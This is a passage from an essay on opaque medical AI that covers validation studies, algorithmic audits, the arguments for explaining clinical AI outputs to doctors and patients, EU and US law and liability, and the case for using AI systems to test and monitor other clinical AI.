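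Durán and Jongsma accept that a reliable process justifies only the belief that the output is correct. A doctor still has to decide how to act on it, which raises ethical questions that can't be settled by showing the output is accurate. Holm (2023) goes further in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine* and argues that validation alone is not enough.

An old problem for reliabilism is how to decide which process to assess. In *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*, Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022) tested a neural network that detects hip fractures on X-rays. It misclassified 2.5% of all the images, but three of the six that showed abnormal bones or joints. For a patient with Paget's disease, which deforms bone, the overall error rate is falsely reassuring. But choosing the right group of patients to look at requires knowing,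 or finding out, that deformed bones affect the model.

### From a test set to a trial

The hip-fracture network also shows what each level of testing can reveal. Its developers trained it on 45,786 images from the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia. They first tested it on images from the same hospital that they had held out of training, showing 200 hips with fractures and 200 without. The network's AUROC was 0.994, compared with 0.969 for five radiologists.

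That comparison somewhat disadvantaged the radiologists. They had no clinical notes, and in the main analysis the researchers counted "likely fracture, needs further imaging" as a missed fracture. Counting such answers as positive raised the radiologists' figure to 0.985.

A held-out test shows whether a model has only memorised its training examples. It can't detect a shortcut that works equally well in the training and test data, which is why the pneumonia network in the New York study seemed so accurate until researchers tried it in Indiana. External validation tests the model on patients from elsewhere. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did this with 81 images from Stanford in California, and the AUROC barely changed, at 0.980.

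The sensitivity, however, fell from 95.5% to 75.0%. The network missed 10 of the 40 fractures at Stanford; at its Adelaide sensitivity, it would have missed about two. It still ranked the images well, but more of the fractures scored below the alert threshold of 0.62 that the researchers had chosen in Adelaide. They judged the network clinically unusable at Stanford with that threshold. Lowering it to 0.0001 raised the sensitivity to 97%, with a specificity of 88%, but they chose the new threshold using the same images they then used to measure the result.

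Even a good external result doesn't show that patients benefit. *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design* (Oakden-Rayner, 2021) describes the computer-aided detection programs that US breast clinics adopted in the 1990s and 2000s. The programs did well in laboratory studies but brought no clinical benefit and may have done harm. A hospital can learn more by running a model silently on current patients, but doctors don't see the outputs, so the hospital can't learn how they would respond.

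A randomised trial assigns patients by chance to care with or without the AI system and compares their outcomes. Oakden-Rayner notes that such trials are slow, expensive and commercially risky, and that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed companies to sell low- and medium-risk systems without one. Babic and colleagues pointed out in the same year that most AI devices had reached the US market through a procedure that requires only that a device be substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

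### A trial in breast screening

The MASAI trial in Sweden tested a commercial neural network that reads mammograms. Between 2021 and 2022, the researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to standard Swedish screening, in which two radiologists read each examination, or to screening with AI support. In the AI group, the network gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score and, in the riskier examinations, marks on suspicious areas, but they could not see how the network had produced either.

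| | With AI support | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The main outcome in the trial's final results, published in 2026, was interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round. The researchers aimed to show that AI support didn't lead to substantially more of them, and they succeeded. The difference between 82 cases with AI support and 93 without it could easily be due to chance, so the trial doesn't show that AI support reduces interval cancers.

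This is much better evidence than an AUROC, and nobody had to explain the network to obtain it. But the trial didn't measure whether fewer women died, and some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. It also tested the network as part of a procedure in which at least one radiologist looked at every examination. Blackman reviewed the arguments about explainability and found the case against black boxes compelling when they act autonomously, but not for all medical AI that lacks explanations. The network in MASAI didn't act autonomously, so the trial's results don't show what would happen if a hospital let it read mammograms alone.

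### How software differs from a drug

Many doctors know little about the trials behind the drugs they prescribe. Babic and colleagues say doctors can still trust an approved drug because the FDA and other experts have examined it, and that medical AI could earn trust the same way. The comparison works only if evidence about an AI system stays valid for as long and in as many places as evidence about a drug.

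*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) points out an important difference between drugs and AI systems. Everyone who takes a drug receives the same molecule, though their bodies respond differently, whereas an AI system's output depends on the details of each input, including details unrelated to the disease. One skin-cancer model, for example, responded to the ink marks that surgeons draw near suspicious moles. A hospital that marks moles differently could get different results from the same software.

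Epic's sepsis score is the best-known example of a model that did much worse in an outside test. Hundreds of US hospitals were already using the model when researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of its 2018 version in 2021, covering 38,455 hospital stays. Epic had reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63. The score triggered an alert in 18% of all stays and still missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, and 12% of the alerts were correct.

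Epic recommended that hospitals train the 2022 version on their own records before using it, and that version has done better in outside tests. This history supports the case for validation because the researchers found the problem by comparing scores with outcomes, without any explanation of the model. But they published their results three years after the 2018 version's release, when the model was already affecting care, so validation protects patients only if someone requires it before use.

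Clinical AI systems also change more than drugs do. Aspirin is the same molecule it was a century ago, but Epic replaced one kind of model with another after four years, and a trial of the first version would have shown very little about the second. The problem is worse for language models, which companies replace more often. London's rule that a system should do only the tasks people have tested is also hard to apply to language models. A fracture detector answers one question, but a system that talks to heart patients has to respond to whatever they write, and a test set can cover only a small part of that.

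Supporters of validation reply that hospitals should keep testing. Each hospital can test the model on its own recent patients, set a suitable threshold, and repeat the test at intervals and after every update. Liu and colleagues suggest agreeing in advance on a "hard stop", a minimum level of performance below which the hospital immediately withdraws the model. Automated monitors could check individual outputs between tests.

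But local testing requires enough cases. With 40 fractures at Stanford, the 95% confidence interval for the 75% sensitivity runs from about 59% to 87%. A small hospital might need years to collect that many cases of a rarer condition, and the developer might have updated the model by then. Hospitals also may never learn whether a model was wrong, for example if it labels a scan normal and the patient doesn't come back.

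### An audit carried out by people

Average accuracy is also a poor measure of how a system performs on unusual patients. Liu and colleagues therefore propose an audit to look for the worst mistakes a system could make. They adapted the method from a general framework for auditing AI within companies, and their main example is the hip-fracture network.

In the first step, scoping, the auditors write down what the system is for and what it should achieve. The network was meant to detect fractures of the upper thigh bone in emergency patients, so that doctors could admit them to an orthopaedic team and order more imaging if necessary. The intended benefits included faster surgery and fewer unnecessary scans.

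The auditors then map the system and the care around it, and list what could go wrong at each stage. They rank the risks using failure modes and effects analysis, an engineering method that normally combines how severe a failure would be, how often it might happen and how likely staff are to notice it in time. The hip audit scored severity and frequency from 1 to 4. A severity of 4 meant the failure could cause injury or death, and a frequency of 4 meant several times a day. The auditors left out the likelihood of noticing because staff would have struggled to notice most of the failures. The resulting numbers only show which risks to examine first, and a low number doesn't mean a system is safe.

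Next, the auditors collect material such as test data, earlier evaluations and a description of the training data. They don't need to see the model's parameters. Liu and colleagues say auditors can get most of the same benefit by submitting new cases and looking at the outputs, so a company could allow an audit without revealing how its model works.

Testing is the most important stage before the auditors act on what they find. In the hip audit, they first compared the network's performance across groups chosen in advance, including age, sex and type of fracture, and saw nothing clearly wrong. They had no data on race or ethnicity, so they couldn't compare those groups. A radiologist then looked at all ten images the network had got wrong, nine missed fractures and one false alarm, and found abnormal bones surprisingly often. The auditors went back through all 400 images to label such cases.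 They found six, and the network had misclassified three of them.

With so few cases, the true error rate for abnormal bones could be anywhere from about 12% to 88%. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues accept that such findings are statistically unreliable, because they aim to find possible dangers that a larger study can confirm. Still, the result shows that choosing groups in advance isn't enough, because nobody had thought of abnormal bones as a group before reading the errors.

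The radiologist also found that the network had missed a badly displaced fracture that a person would find easy to see. Saliency maps suggested that the network may have missed it because it relied mainly on the inner edge of the bone and often made little use of the outer edge, even where that edge was clearly broken. In this image, the displaced pieces happened to form a plausible unbroken curve along the inner side. The researchers treat this explanation as a guess, since it rests on one case and saliency maps have known faults. Auditors can still use such an explanation to decide what to test next, without asking a doctor to rely on it for a patient.

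An audit can also include adversarial testing, in which people change the inputs to make the model fail. Liu and colleagues cite researchers who showed that the left and right markers on chest X-rays, and the position of the patient's shoulders, could mislead a COVID-19 detector.

In the last step, the auditors decide what to do about the risks. Developers can retrain the model, move the threshold or change the instructions. Hospitals can add human checks, stop using the model for some patients or withdraw it. For the hip-fracture network, the auditors recommended monitoring patients with deformed bones further and excluding them if the problem proved real. Auditors then write a report and plan the next audit.

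The example audit wasn't independent, because Lauren Oakden-Rayner, who carried it out, had helped develop both the network and the audit method. Liu and colleagues leave open who should do audits in practice. Few clinicians have all the clinical, statistical and computing skills required, which medical schools don't usually teach together. Audits also take time. One radiologist could study ten errors closely, but Epic's sepsis score produces 96 outputs a day for every patient, in hundreds of hospitals.

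## The case that clinicians and patients are owed reasons

Even after a hospital has thoroughly tested and audited a black box, a doctor and patient deciding what to do may have questions that the results don't answer. Several philosophers argue that doctors and patients are therefore owed reasons as well as accuracy, though they disagree about what those reasons should contain. Lawmakers in Europe and the US have adopted parts of this demand.

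### The Explanation View and the Validation View

Holm asks when a clinician is justified in using a black box's output. On the Validation View, she is justified if the system has met medicine's safety and reliability standards for drugs and devices. On the Explanation View, she must also have a post-hoc explanation that lets her understand why the system produced the output.

The two views conflict over a validated system that comes without explanations, but both could be wrong. Such a system might need something more than validation, and that might not be an explanation of the model. Much of Holm's argument supports only the weaker claim that validation is not enough.

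Holm first defends explanations against two criticisms. The first is that a heat map shows which part of a lung image mattered but not what mattered about it, so a doctor will tend to assume that the system relied on whatever she sees there. Holm replies that developers could add text naming the feature. The second is that a post-hoc explanation misdescribes the model. He compares such explanations to the ideal gas law, which simplifies how gases behave but still helps people understand them. But physicists know at which pressures and temperatures the gas law fails, while a doctor looking at a heat map doesn't know when it is misleading. Holm accepts that explanation methods don't yet meet that standard, and claims only that it would be premature to assume they never will.

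Holm's main argument starts from evidence-based medicine, which McCoy and colleagues used to reach the opposite conclusion. He points out that its founders wanted doctors to combine trial results with their own judgement and respect for what each patient values. In practice this means shared decision-making, in which doctor and patient discuss the evidence and the patient works out what she prefers. A doctor who can't say why the AI ranked one treatment above another has less to contribute to that discussion.

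### Mary's treatment

Holm takes his main example from the philosophers Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch. In it, an opaque system ranks treatments for a woman with breast cancer named Mary. It puts removing both breasts first and lists the likely side effects. Chemotherapy and hormone treatment come much lower, and nobody can say why. Bjerring and Busch assume the system is more accurate than any specialist, so Mary's doctor ought to take its ranking as seriously as a GP would take an expert's reading of a scan.

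Mary would much rather have hormone treatment. Her doctor can tell her the side effects of each option and how reliable the system is, but not why it ranked hormone treatment so low. If the low ranking reflects the genetics of her tumour, she has little reason to think she will be an exception. If it reflects the many women in the training data who stopped taking their tablets, and Mary is sure she would keep taking hers, the ranking may not apply to her. Bjerring and Busch conclude that she can't make an informed decision. Gerdes (2024), in *The role of explainability in AI-supported medical decision-making*, adds that without this information she can't give informed consent either.

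A ranking doesn't tell Mary how much better surgery is than hormone treatment, and she could learn that without knowing how the model works. If the system estimated that 91% of women like her would be alive ten years after surgery and 89% ten years after hormone treatment, she might well choose hormone treatment. If the second figure were 60%, she might choose surgery. She could make either choice without knowing how the system reached the figures. The case is therefore stronger against a bare ranking than against black boxes in general.

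Patients also take drugs that nobody can fully explain. Bjerring and Busch reply that a doctor can at least say who took part in a drug's trials and how the researchers measured its effect. But the developers of a well-tested AI system can provide the same information. The objection still holds in one respect, because the developers can't say which facts about Mary moved hormone treatment down the list.

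Holm limits his conclusion to decisions that doctors and patients should share, and accepts that a doctor may sometimes be justified in relying on validation alone. Gerdes likewise thinks a lack of explanation may be acceptable when little is at stake. Her example is a black box at a Copenhagen hospital that scores knee arthritis to help sort patients referred by their GPs for an MRI scan.

No forecast, however accurate or well explained, could settle Mary's choice by itself. Somebody has to decide how much losing her breasts matters compared with a better chance of survival, and that can't be worked out from the data. Holm therefore thinks it is misleading to call an AI system "better than experts" in the clinic, where predicting outcomes is only part of an expert's work.

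### Justification in the patient's own terms

Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2024), in *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)*, start from values and conclude that explaining the model would often fail to address the real issue. In their example, Alice has advanced cancer and months to live, and she wants to survive until her granddaughter's birth in six months. An algorithm designed to maximise quality-adjusted life years, which count a year at half of full health as half a year, recommends palliative care instead of chemotherapy. Her doctor, Bob, would have chosen chemotherapy, but he follows the algorithm because studies show it does better than doctors on average.

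Bob can't tell from the algorithm's aim whether its advice suits Alice. The algorithm may not have factored in the birth. It may also have predicted that chemotherapy would make her so ill that she would prefer to stop, or that she would die before the birth either way. Muralidharan and colleagues argue that if Bob automatically accepts or rejects the recommendation, he makes the decision for her, which is paternalistic.

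Even a trustworthy assurance that a treatment is best can't replace the reasons for it. In one hypothetical case, a doctor tells a patient that he has known her for thirty years and that this option is the best one for her. Even if he is right and she has good grounds to believe him, he has taken over a decision that was hers. She needs to see for herself how the treatment serves her priorities.

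Developers could ask patients about their values and feed the answers into the algorithm. But a questionnaire covering everything that might matter would be unbearably long, and the answers could soon be out of date. A patient who doesn't want six more months of suffering may change her mind when she learns that her daughter is pregnant.

Muralidharan and colleagues instead propose a hypothetical system called Justifiable AI. A black box makes a recommendation, and a language model then writes one or more arguments for it, stating what a patient would have to value for the recommendation to be right. The arguments don't have to describe how the black box reached its recommendation. In Alice's case, the language model writes that chemotherapy would give her only six more months and moderately reduce her quality of life. Bob checks the medical claims. Alice replies that six months is exactly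 what she wants, and they choose chemotherapy.

That freedom can lead people to reject a correct recommendation. Suppose the black box recommended palliative care because of a pattern in Alice's blood results that predicts death within weeks of starting chemotherapy. The language model doesn't detect the pattern and writes the argument about quality of life instead. Alice rebuts that argument, and she and Bob reject a recommendation that was right for a reason neither of them saw. Rebutting an invented argument doesn't show that the recommendation was wrong.

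### Reasons a doctor can argue with

Two of the philosophers who proposed Justifiable AI later co-wrote a paper with a different emphasis. Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025), in *Critical Engagement*, compare a language model that can defend any output to a gifted rhetorician whom a doctor hires to justify all her decisions. The better the rhetorician, the less a patient can learn from his arguments about whether the doctor is right. They accept that a system that also pointed out the black box's mistakes could be very useful, but they think a faithful explanation offers something extra. If the model predicts well, such an explanation describes a way of reasoning that has succeeded on real patients.

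Lim and colleagues are mainly interested in what doctors could do with such an account. In one example, a doctor prefers treatment X, but the system recommends treatment Y, partly because of the patient's ethnicity. She looks into it, learns that people of that ethnicity have a higher genetic risk of a certain disease, and changes her mind. In another case, she might find that the system had relied on a spurious link and keep to her own plan. They call this critical engagement, in which the doctor assesses the system's reasons as she would a colleague's, then revises or keeps her own judgement.

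If the system gives no reasons, the clinician has two bad options. She can stick to X, knowing that the system is right more often than she is, or switch to Y without knowing what was wrong with X. Lim and colleagues think she loses some integrity if she switches, because she acts against her own judgement without a reason she can state. She might also make up a reason for Y and mislead both herself and the patient.

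Explanations could also teach doctors something. One model of outcomes after cardiac arrest gave weight to creatinine, a blood measure of kidney function, in patients on a machine that takes over the work of the heart and lungs. Researchers later included creatinine in a new score for deciding who should get that treatment. This is a good argument for giving explanations to researchers, but a weaker one for giving them to a doctor treating a patient, who has no time to find out whether a surprising link is real.

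To support critical engagement, an explanation has to match the model closely, be in plain language, and name factors that a doctor can think about. An explanation can match the model closely without naming such factors. Muralidharan and colleagues imagine a system that recommends palliative care partly because the patient likes badminton. Lim and colleagues reply that the doctor could take badminton as a sign of an active life and discuss that with the patient. But the doctor would be guessing what the system had detected, which is close to inventing reasons, which they warn against.

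They claim only that transparency has value and that hospitals should weigh it against accuracy and speed. In an emergency, the harm from taking time to study an explanation could outweigh the benefit. They also suggest that critical engagement could reduce automation bias, which experiments can test.

### The power to contest a decision

Patients who ask for an explanation may want to know something other than how the model works. In *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, Ploug and Holm (2025) list questions that a patient might reasonably ask after a diagnosis that involved AI. (This is Søren Holm, not Sune Holm of the Explanation View.) The questions include what the AI advised, why the doctor followed it, how good it is, what information it used, whether it is racially biased and who stands to profit from it. A patient may also ask why she has this disease when her neighbour, with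 the same symptoms, has another.

Listing the inputs that most influenced the output would answer few of these questions. Ploug and Holm trace the questions to surprise, suspicion and a wish for certainty. A patient who wants certainty needs to know how accurate the system is and why the doctor relied on it. A surprised patient needs to know why the diagnosis is X rather than Y. Doctors can often explain this because they usually reach a diagnosis by comparing possible causes. Most AI systems don't explicitly compare alternatives, and common explanation methods don't show why the system rejected a particular alternative.

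A suspicious patient may want to challenge the decision. Gerdes summarises earlier work in which Ploug and Holm proposed a right to contest AI diagnoses. They argued that patients would need information about the data, the risk of bias, the system's performance, and the division of labour between the system and the doctor. In some cases they would add a right to a second opinion. Hospitals could provide most of this information even for a complete black box.

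Gerdes objects that such material could overwhelm a frightened patient on top of the news about her health, and that even a patient who understands data science may not be able to judge clinical data. Gerdes thinks the framework would work better as a checklist for the people who decide which systems a hospital buys. That seems right for questions about training data, but it is less convincing for whether the doctor followed the system's advice, which any patient could understand and might want to challenge.

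The four arguments require different things of an explanation, and a system could satisfy one of them while failing the others.

| Argument | What the explanation must contain | Must it match the model's computation? |
|---|---|---|
| Shared decision-making (Holm) | Why the system favoured this option, in enough detail to discuss the alternatives | Roughly, as a useful simplification |
| Justification to the patient (Muralidharan and colleagues) | The values and assumptions that would make the recommendation right for her | No |
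| Critical engagement (Lim and colleagues) | The factors that produced the output, in plain language | Yes, closely |
| Contesting a decision (Ploug and Holm) | The data, accuracy, bias tests and role of the AI, and why the doctor ruled out other diagnoses | Only where the patient asks about the model itself |

### Is this a double standard?

Doctors can't always explain their own judgements, as London points out, and the reasons they do give may not be what influenced them. Critics say hospitals that accept this from doctors apply a double standard when they demand more of machines. Gerdes quotes Zerilli and colleagues, who think the required transparency should depend on the stakes of a decision and not on who or what makes it.

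The double-standard objection works against anyone who demands a complete explanation, but few people do. Gerdes argues that since patients accept partial explanations from doctors, they should also accept a partial explanation from a validated AI system. This answers the objection, but it doesn't show that patients can do without reasons altogether.

A doctor's reasons also differ from a machine's. Lim and colleagues cite Uwe Peters, who notes that people tend to regulate themselves by the reasons they give. If a doctor says she won't prescribe a drug because of a patient's kidneys, her colleagues can expect her to be careful with the next patient who has kidney disease, and can hold her to it. Text that a language model generates to defend another system's output gives no basis for that expectation, because the text doesn't affect the other system's output for the next patient.

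Other critics say patients care about results. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* points out that nobody asks how a hammer works, only whether the person using it did a good job. On this view, patients want to know how a treatment will affect their lives, and they can't learn that from an explanation of how the algorithm works.

The evidence on what patients want is mixed. The citizens' juries that Hatherley and colleagues cite cared less about interpretability in healthcare than elsewhere, but Gerdes reports a Danish survey in which the public's first priority was that doctors remain responsible for treatment, followed by explainability and then testing for discrimination. Ploug and Holm themselves expect that many patients, perhaps most, will accept what their doctor says without asking for anything more.

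If a patient says she prefers a more accurate system over an explainable one, respecting her autonomy means using the more accurate system. Another patient who wants reasons still has a claim to them. A hospital can accommodate both patients if it can provide explanations on request, but not if its only system can't produce any.

### What European law requires

Hospitals and manufacturers have to follow the law, even if philosophers leave open how much explanation is enough. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, imposes its main duties on high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk under either of two annexes. Annex III lists uses, such as deciding who qualifies for public healthcare and triaging emergency patients. Annex I lists existing product laws, including the EU's regulations on medical devices. An AI system that counts as a medical device is high-risk if those regulations require an outside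 body to assess it, as they do for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment.

The Omnibus, a 2026 law that amended the Act, postponed the duties for Annex III uses to 2 December 2027 and those for Annex I products to 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in medical devices, such as a network that reads mammograms. Systems on the market by then are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. The duties may change again, because in December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of Annex I where most of the duties would no longer apply directly.

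Article 13 requires manufacturers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover matters such as accuracy and known risks, but they must describe features that help explain the output only "where applicable". A manufacturer could probably comply by providing good instructions without explaining individual outputs, which is much less than the Explanation View requires.

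Article 14 requires manufacturers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and decide to disregard or reverse it. A doctor can reverse an output she doesn't understand, but she will find it harder to know when to do so.

Article 86 comes closest to giving patients a right to reasons. Someone significantly affected by a decision based on a high-risk system's output can ask the organisation that used the system for an explanation if she thinks the decision has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This is closer to the information Ploug and Holm want for contesting decisions than to an account of the model.

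But Article 86, the Act's one individual right to an explanation, covers only the uses listed in Annex III, which leaves out most diagnostic AI. Once the Annex III rules apply, a patient sent to the back of the queue by an emergency triage system could probably rely on it, but a woman whose cancer was missed by an AI mammogram reader could not if the reader is high-risk only because it is a medical device.

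The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Ploug and Holm think a charitable reading would include an explanation of how the system processed that person's data. But the right mainly concerns decisions that a machine makes alone, and most clinical AI advises a doctor. In a 2023 case about credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice held that a score can itself be an automated decision if somebody else relies on it heavily. It is unclear whether that ruling would apply to a hospital whose doctors almost always follow a risk score.

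### What US law requires

US law gives companies an incentive to make software explainable. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some decision-support software does not count as a medical device, so its maker can sell it without FDA review. To qualify, the software must be for health professionals and let them independently review the basis of its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software when deciding how to treat a patient. Software that analyses medical images can't qualify, however explainable it is, and neither can an agent that advises heart patients directly.

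The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. It recommends that developers describe in plain language how the algorithm works, what data they based it on and how well it did in clinical validation. The software should also show the professional the relevant facts about the patient, including any that are missing. The FDA doesn't consider this enough when a decision is so urgent that the professional has no time to review the basis for the recommendation. In the revision, the agency also loosened the rules by saying it did not intend to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

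A developer that can't or won't reveal the basis of its software's recommendations can still sell the software, but the FDA regulates it as a device. In effect, US law accepts either reasons that a professional can review or scrutiny by a regulator. Neither route guarantees that the stated reasons match what the model computes, because the guidance sets no measure of how closely they must match.

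### Monitoring and human oversight after release

Under the AI Act, manufacturers of high-risk systems will have to collect and analyse performance data for as long as a system is in use. Hospitals will have to monitor the system according to its instructions, assign trained people to oversee it and report serious incidents. The EU's medical device regulations already require manufacturers to monitor their products after sale.

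US duties depend more on somebody noticing harm. Manufacturers must tell the FDA when a device may have caused a death or serious injury, and hospitals have reporting duties too. The FDA can order further studies of some devices. But no general federal rule requires hospitals to recheck an AI system's accuracy after installing it, so a slow decline could go unreported if nobody connects it with an injury.

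Neither the AI Act nor US device law has a rule that accepts an AI monitor in place of human oversight. Article 14 of the AI Act assigns oversight to "natural persons" but doesn't require them to check every output. A hospital could therefore presumably use an AI monitor to choose which cases people look at, as long as people can still understand the system and step in.

The question arises less often in the US because device law there has no general requirement for human oversight. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which examines retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease and gives a result without a clinician interpreting the image. The evidence for it was a clinical trial, and no second AI system had to check its results.

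### Who is liable when the output is wrong

A patient who suffers harm may have a claim against the doctor, the hospital or the manufacturer. In a US malpractice case, the court usually asks whether the doctor gave the care a reasonably competent doctor would have given. The legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen applied this test to medical AI in 2019 and found that a doctor's liability depends largely on whether she followed standard care.

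Suppose an opaque system recommends an unusually high dose of a cancer drug. A doctor who follows the recommendation may well be liable if the dose injures the patient, because she departed from standard care and can't give a medical reason for it. If she overrides the system and gives the usual dose, she will generally not be liable, even if the higher dose would have saved the patient. If the system recommends the usual dose and she overrides it, she bears the legal risk. Doctors therefore have a legal reason to use AI mainly to confirm what they would have done anyway, which wastes much of the benefit of a system that is more accurate than they are.

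Standard care can change. Once most doctors in a field rely on a system, a doctor who ignores it may have to explain why, which will be difficult if she never knew the reasons for its advice. Jurors may already think this way. In a 2025 experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, mock jurors considered a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. They sided with the patient more often when an AI system had flagged the bleed than when the radiologist had worked without AI.

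A hospital can be liable for its staff's negligence. It may also be at fault itself, for example if it installed a system without checking that it worked on local patients, or ignored the manufacturer's instructions. To win against a US manufacturer, a patient generally has to show that the product was defective or that its warnings were inadequate. One wrong output doesn't prove a defect, since even a good model makes mistakes, and the patient may have no way to find out what went wrong inside a black box.

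The EU has tried to make this easier. Its new Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects even if they weren't careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. If a product's technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, and the patient shows that a defect is likely, the court can presume one unless the company rebuts the presumption. The directive doesn't cover a doctor's decision to follow or override an output, which each country's negligence law still governs. The Commission had proposed a separate directive to ease claims based on fault in the use of AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

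## The case for auditing AI systems with other AI systems

Explanations help only if someone has time to weigh them, and a doctor can't override an output she never looks at. Supporters of AI auditing point out that opaque systems are spreading through hospitals and that staff can't check everything these systems produce. They add that people can test how a system behaves without knowing how it works internally, and that software can run such tests continuously at little cost. They therefore argue that hospitals should use AI systems to test other AI systems before use and monitor them afterwards.

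The spread of clinical AI is easy to document, but the other steps in the argument need more support. By December 2024, the FDA had cleared 1,016 devices that use AI, 777 of them for radiology, according to *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* (Chow, Lee and Wu, 2025). That count excludes programs that hospitals build themselves.

### Why people can't check everything

Some systems produce more output than nurses can check. Epic's sepsis model scores each patient 96 times a day, which adds up to 2,880 scores a day on a ward with 30 patients.

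A single output can also be hard to check. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., *The BMJ*, 2026) describes a specialist who examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound. She thinks a lump is a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the output, the patient may get unnecessary and harmful care. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons and reassure the patient, and if the tool was right, she has delayed cancer treatment and may be liable.

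The FDA, the EU and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI outputs before acting on them. Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that this shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors, and that it relies on the "fragile assumption" that doctors can reliably catch a complex system's errors while looking after patients. A *Lancet* article by Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues, quoted in HIFA's *Who's really in the loop?* (2026), argues that time pressure and automation bias often reduce the review to a cursory approval.

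The thyroid case supports only part of the argument for AI auditors. The specialist looked at the tool's output but had no way to tell whether she or the tool was right. A second AI system would give her a third opinion on the same lump, but it would not resolve the disagreement.

Hospitals could also try to improve human checks. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* lists four things clinicians need: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and a practical way to intervene. A hospital could probably provide all four for a tool that a specialist uses ten times a day, but it couldn't give clinicians the time to assess 2,880 sepsis scores.

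*Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) reports that AI systems alone can do better on complex medical reasoning tasks than people who have access to the same systems. A human check could therefore make some decisions worse, although the article notes that such studies don't reflect the breadth of clinical practice.

Chow and colleagues interviewed 16 radiologists in Europe and the US in 2024 about how they monitor AI. Ten weren't monitoring it, because many of their projects were still at an early validation stage. The most common method was to compare the AI's past results with radiologists' reports by hand. Participants complained most about a lack of time and resources, and one had done the work without pay.

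Some departments could ask radiologists to click a button showing whether they agreed with the AI. One participant said this wasn't monitoring, because some people never click and those who do tend to record errors and ignore correct results. Another pointed out that hospitals buy AI to reduce radiologists' work, and that requiring a click for every scan works against that.

The sample was small, and the researchers chose people with experience of AI or an interest in it, so ordinary departments may well do less. One of the 16 had automated part of the job with software that extracted the diagnosis from each report and listed the cases where the AI disagreed. Others were wary of such tools because the software can also be wrong, an objection that applies to any AI auditor.

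### Testing without looking inside

Auditors learned a great deal about the hip-fracture network from its outputs alone, and an AI auditor can work the same way. To test whether a sepsis score depends on the ward, it can submit the same patient's record twice, changing only the ward. If the predicted risk rises from 12% to 30%, the score depends on the ward, and the auditor has shown this without identifying which of the model's flowcharts caused the change.

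Such a test covers only the cases someone tries, so an auditor that never changes the ward will miss the problem. Some changes also create impossible patients, such as a 20-year-old who has had diabetes for 40 years. A strange prediction in such a case is poor evidence of how the system behaves with real patients.

Software can test far more cases than a person can. A model with 25 inputs, like the stroke models, has 300 pairs of inputs. Testing every combination of a high and a low value for each pair takes 1,200 queries per patient, or 1.2 million for 1,000 patients. A program could run these tests overnight and repeat them after every update. Somebody would still have to investigate what it found, so the full audit may still take a lot of work.

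That program doesn't have to be an AI system. Several of the monitoring methods that Chow and colleagues review are statistical. For example, a hospital can set a normal range for the share of scans a model flags and investigate when the share falls outside it. Another method compares the model's predictions with those of two similar models and marks the cases where the predictions differ.

An AI auditor is more useful for work that needs judgement, such as choosing which of many possible tests to run, reading free text, or noticing that a fracture detector's errors often involve deformed bones. It can also make mistakes on these tasks.

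### Four jobs

People often use "AI auditor" loosely for four jobs, including testing a system before use and monitoring its decisions afterwards. Suppose a language model manages the drugs of patients with heart failure. Before the hospital starts using it, an auditor could submit invented patient cases with steadily rising potassium and check that the model stops increasing a drug that raises potassium further. Once the model is in use, a monitor could either release a proposed dose increase for a patient or send it to a nurse.

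An LLM judge, a language model that scores another system's written output, could grade the message that tells the patient about the new dose. The remaining use for a second system is to explain the first. Muralidharan and colleagues, for example, propose a secondary AI that writes arguments for a black box's recommendation.

| Job | Access | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing a model before use | Permission to submit many cases and record the outputs, plus realistic test cases | It finds faults that researchers planted, and real ones that people missed, without many false alarms |
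| Monitoring single cases | Live inputs and outputs, the patient's record and the power to hold an output | It stops a large share of real errors and holds up few correct outputs, and patients do better |
| Judging written output | The text, the conversation or record behind it, and a scoring guide | Its scores match those of clinicians who read the same texts, above all on dangerous errors |
| Explaining through a secondary AI | For a justification, the recommendation and facts about the patient; for a faithful account, repeated queries or the model's internals | For a justification, its medical claims are true; for a faithful account, it predicts how the output changes when the inputs do |

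Success at one auditing job is weak evidence of success at the others. An audit before use can't catch a patient later mistyping their body weight. A monitor that checks one case at a time might catch that error, but it could easily miss that the system treats women slightly worse than men.

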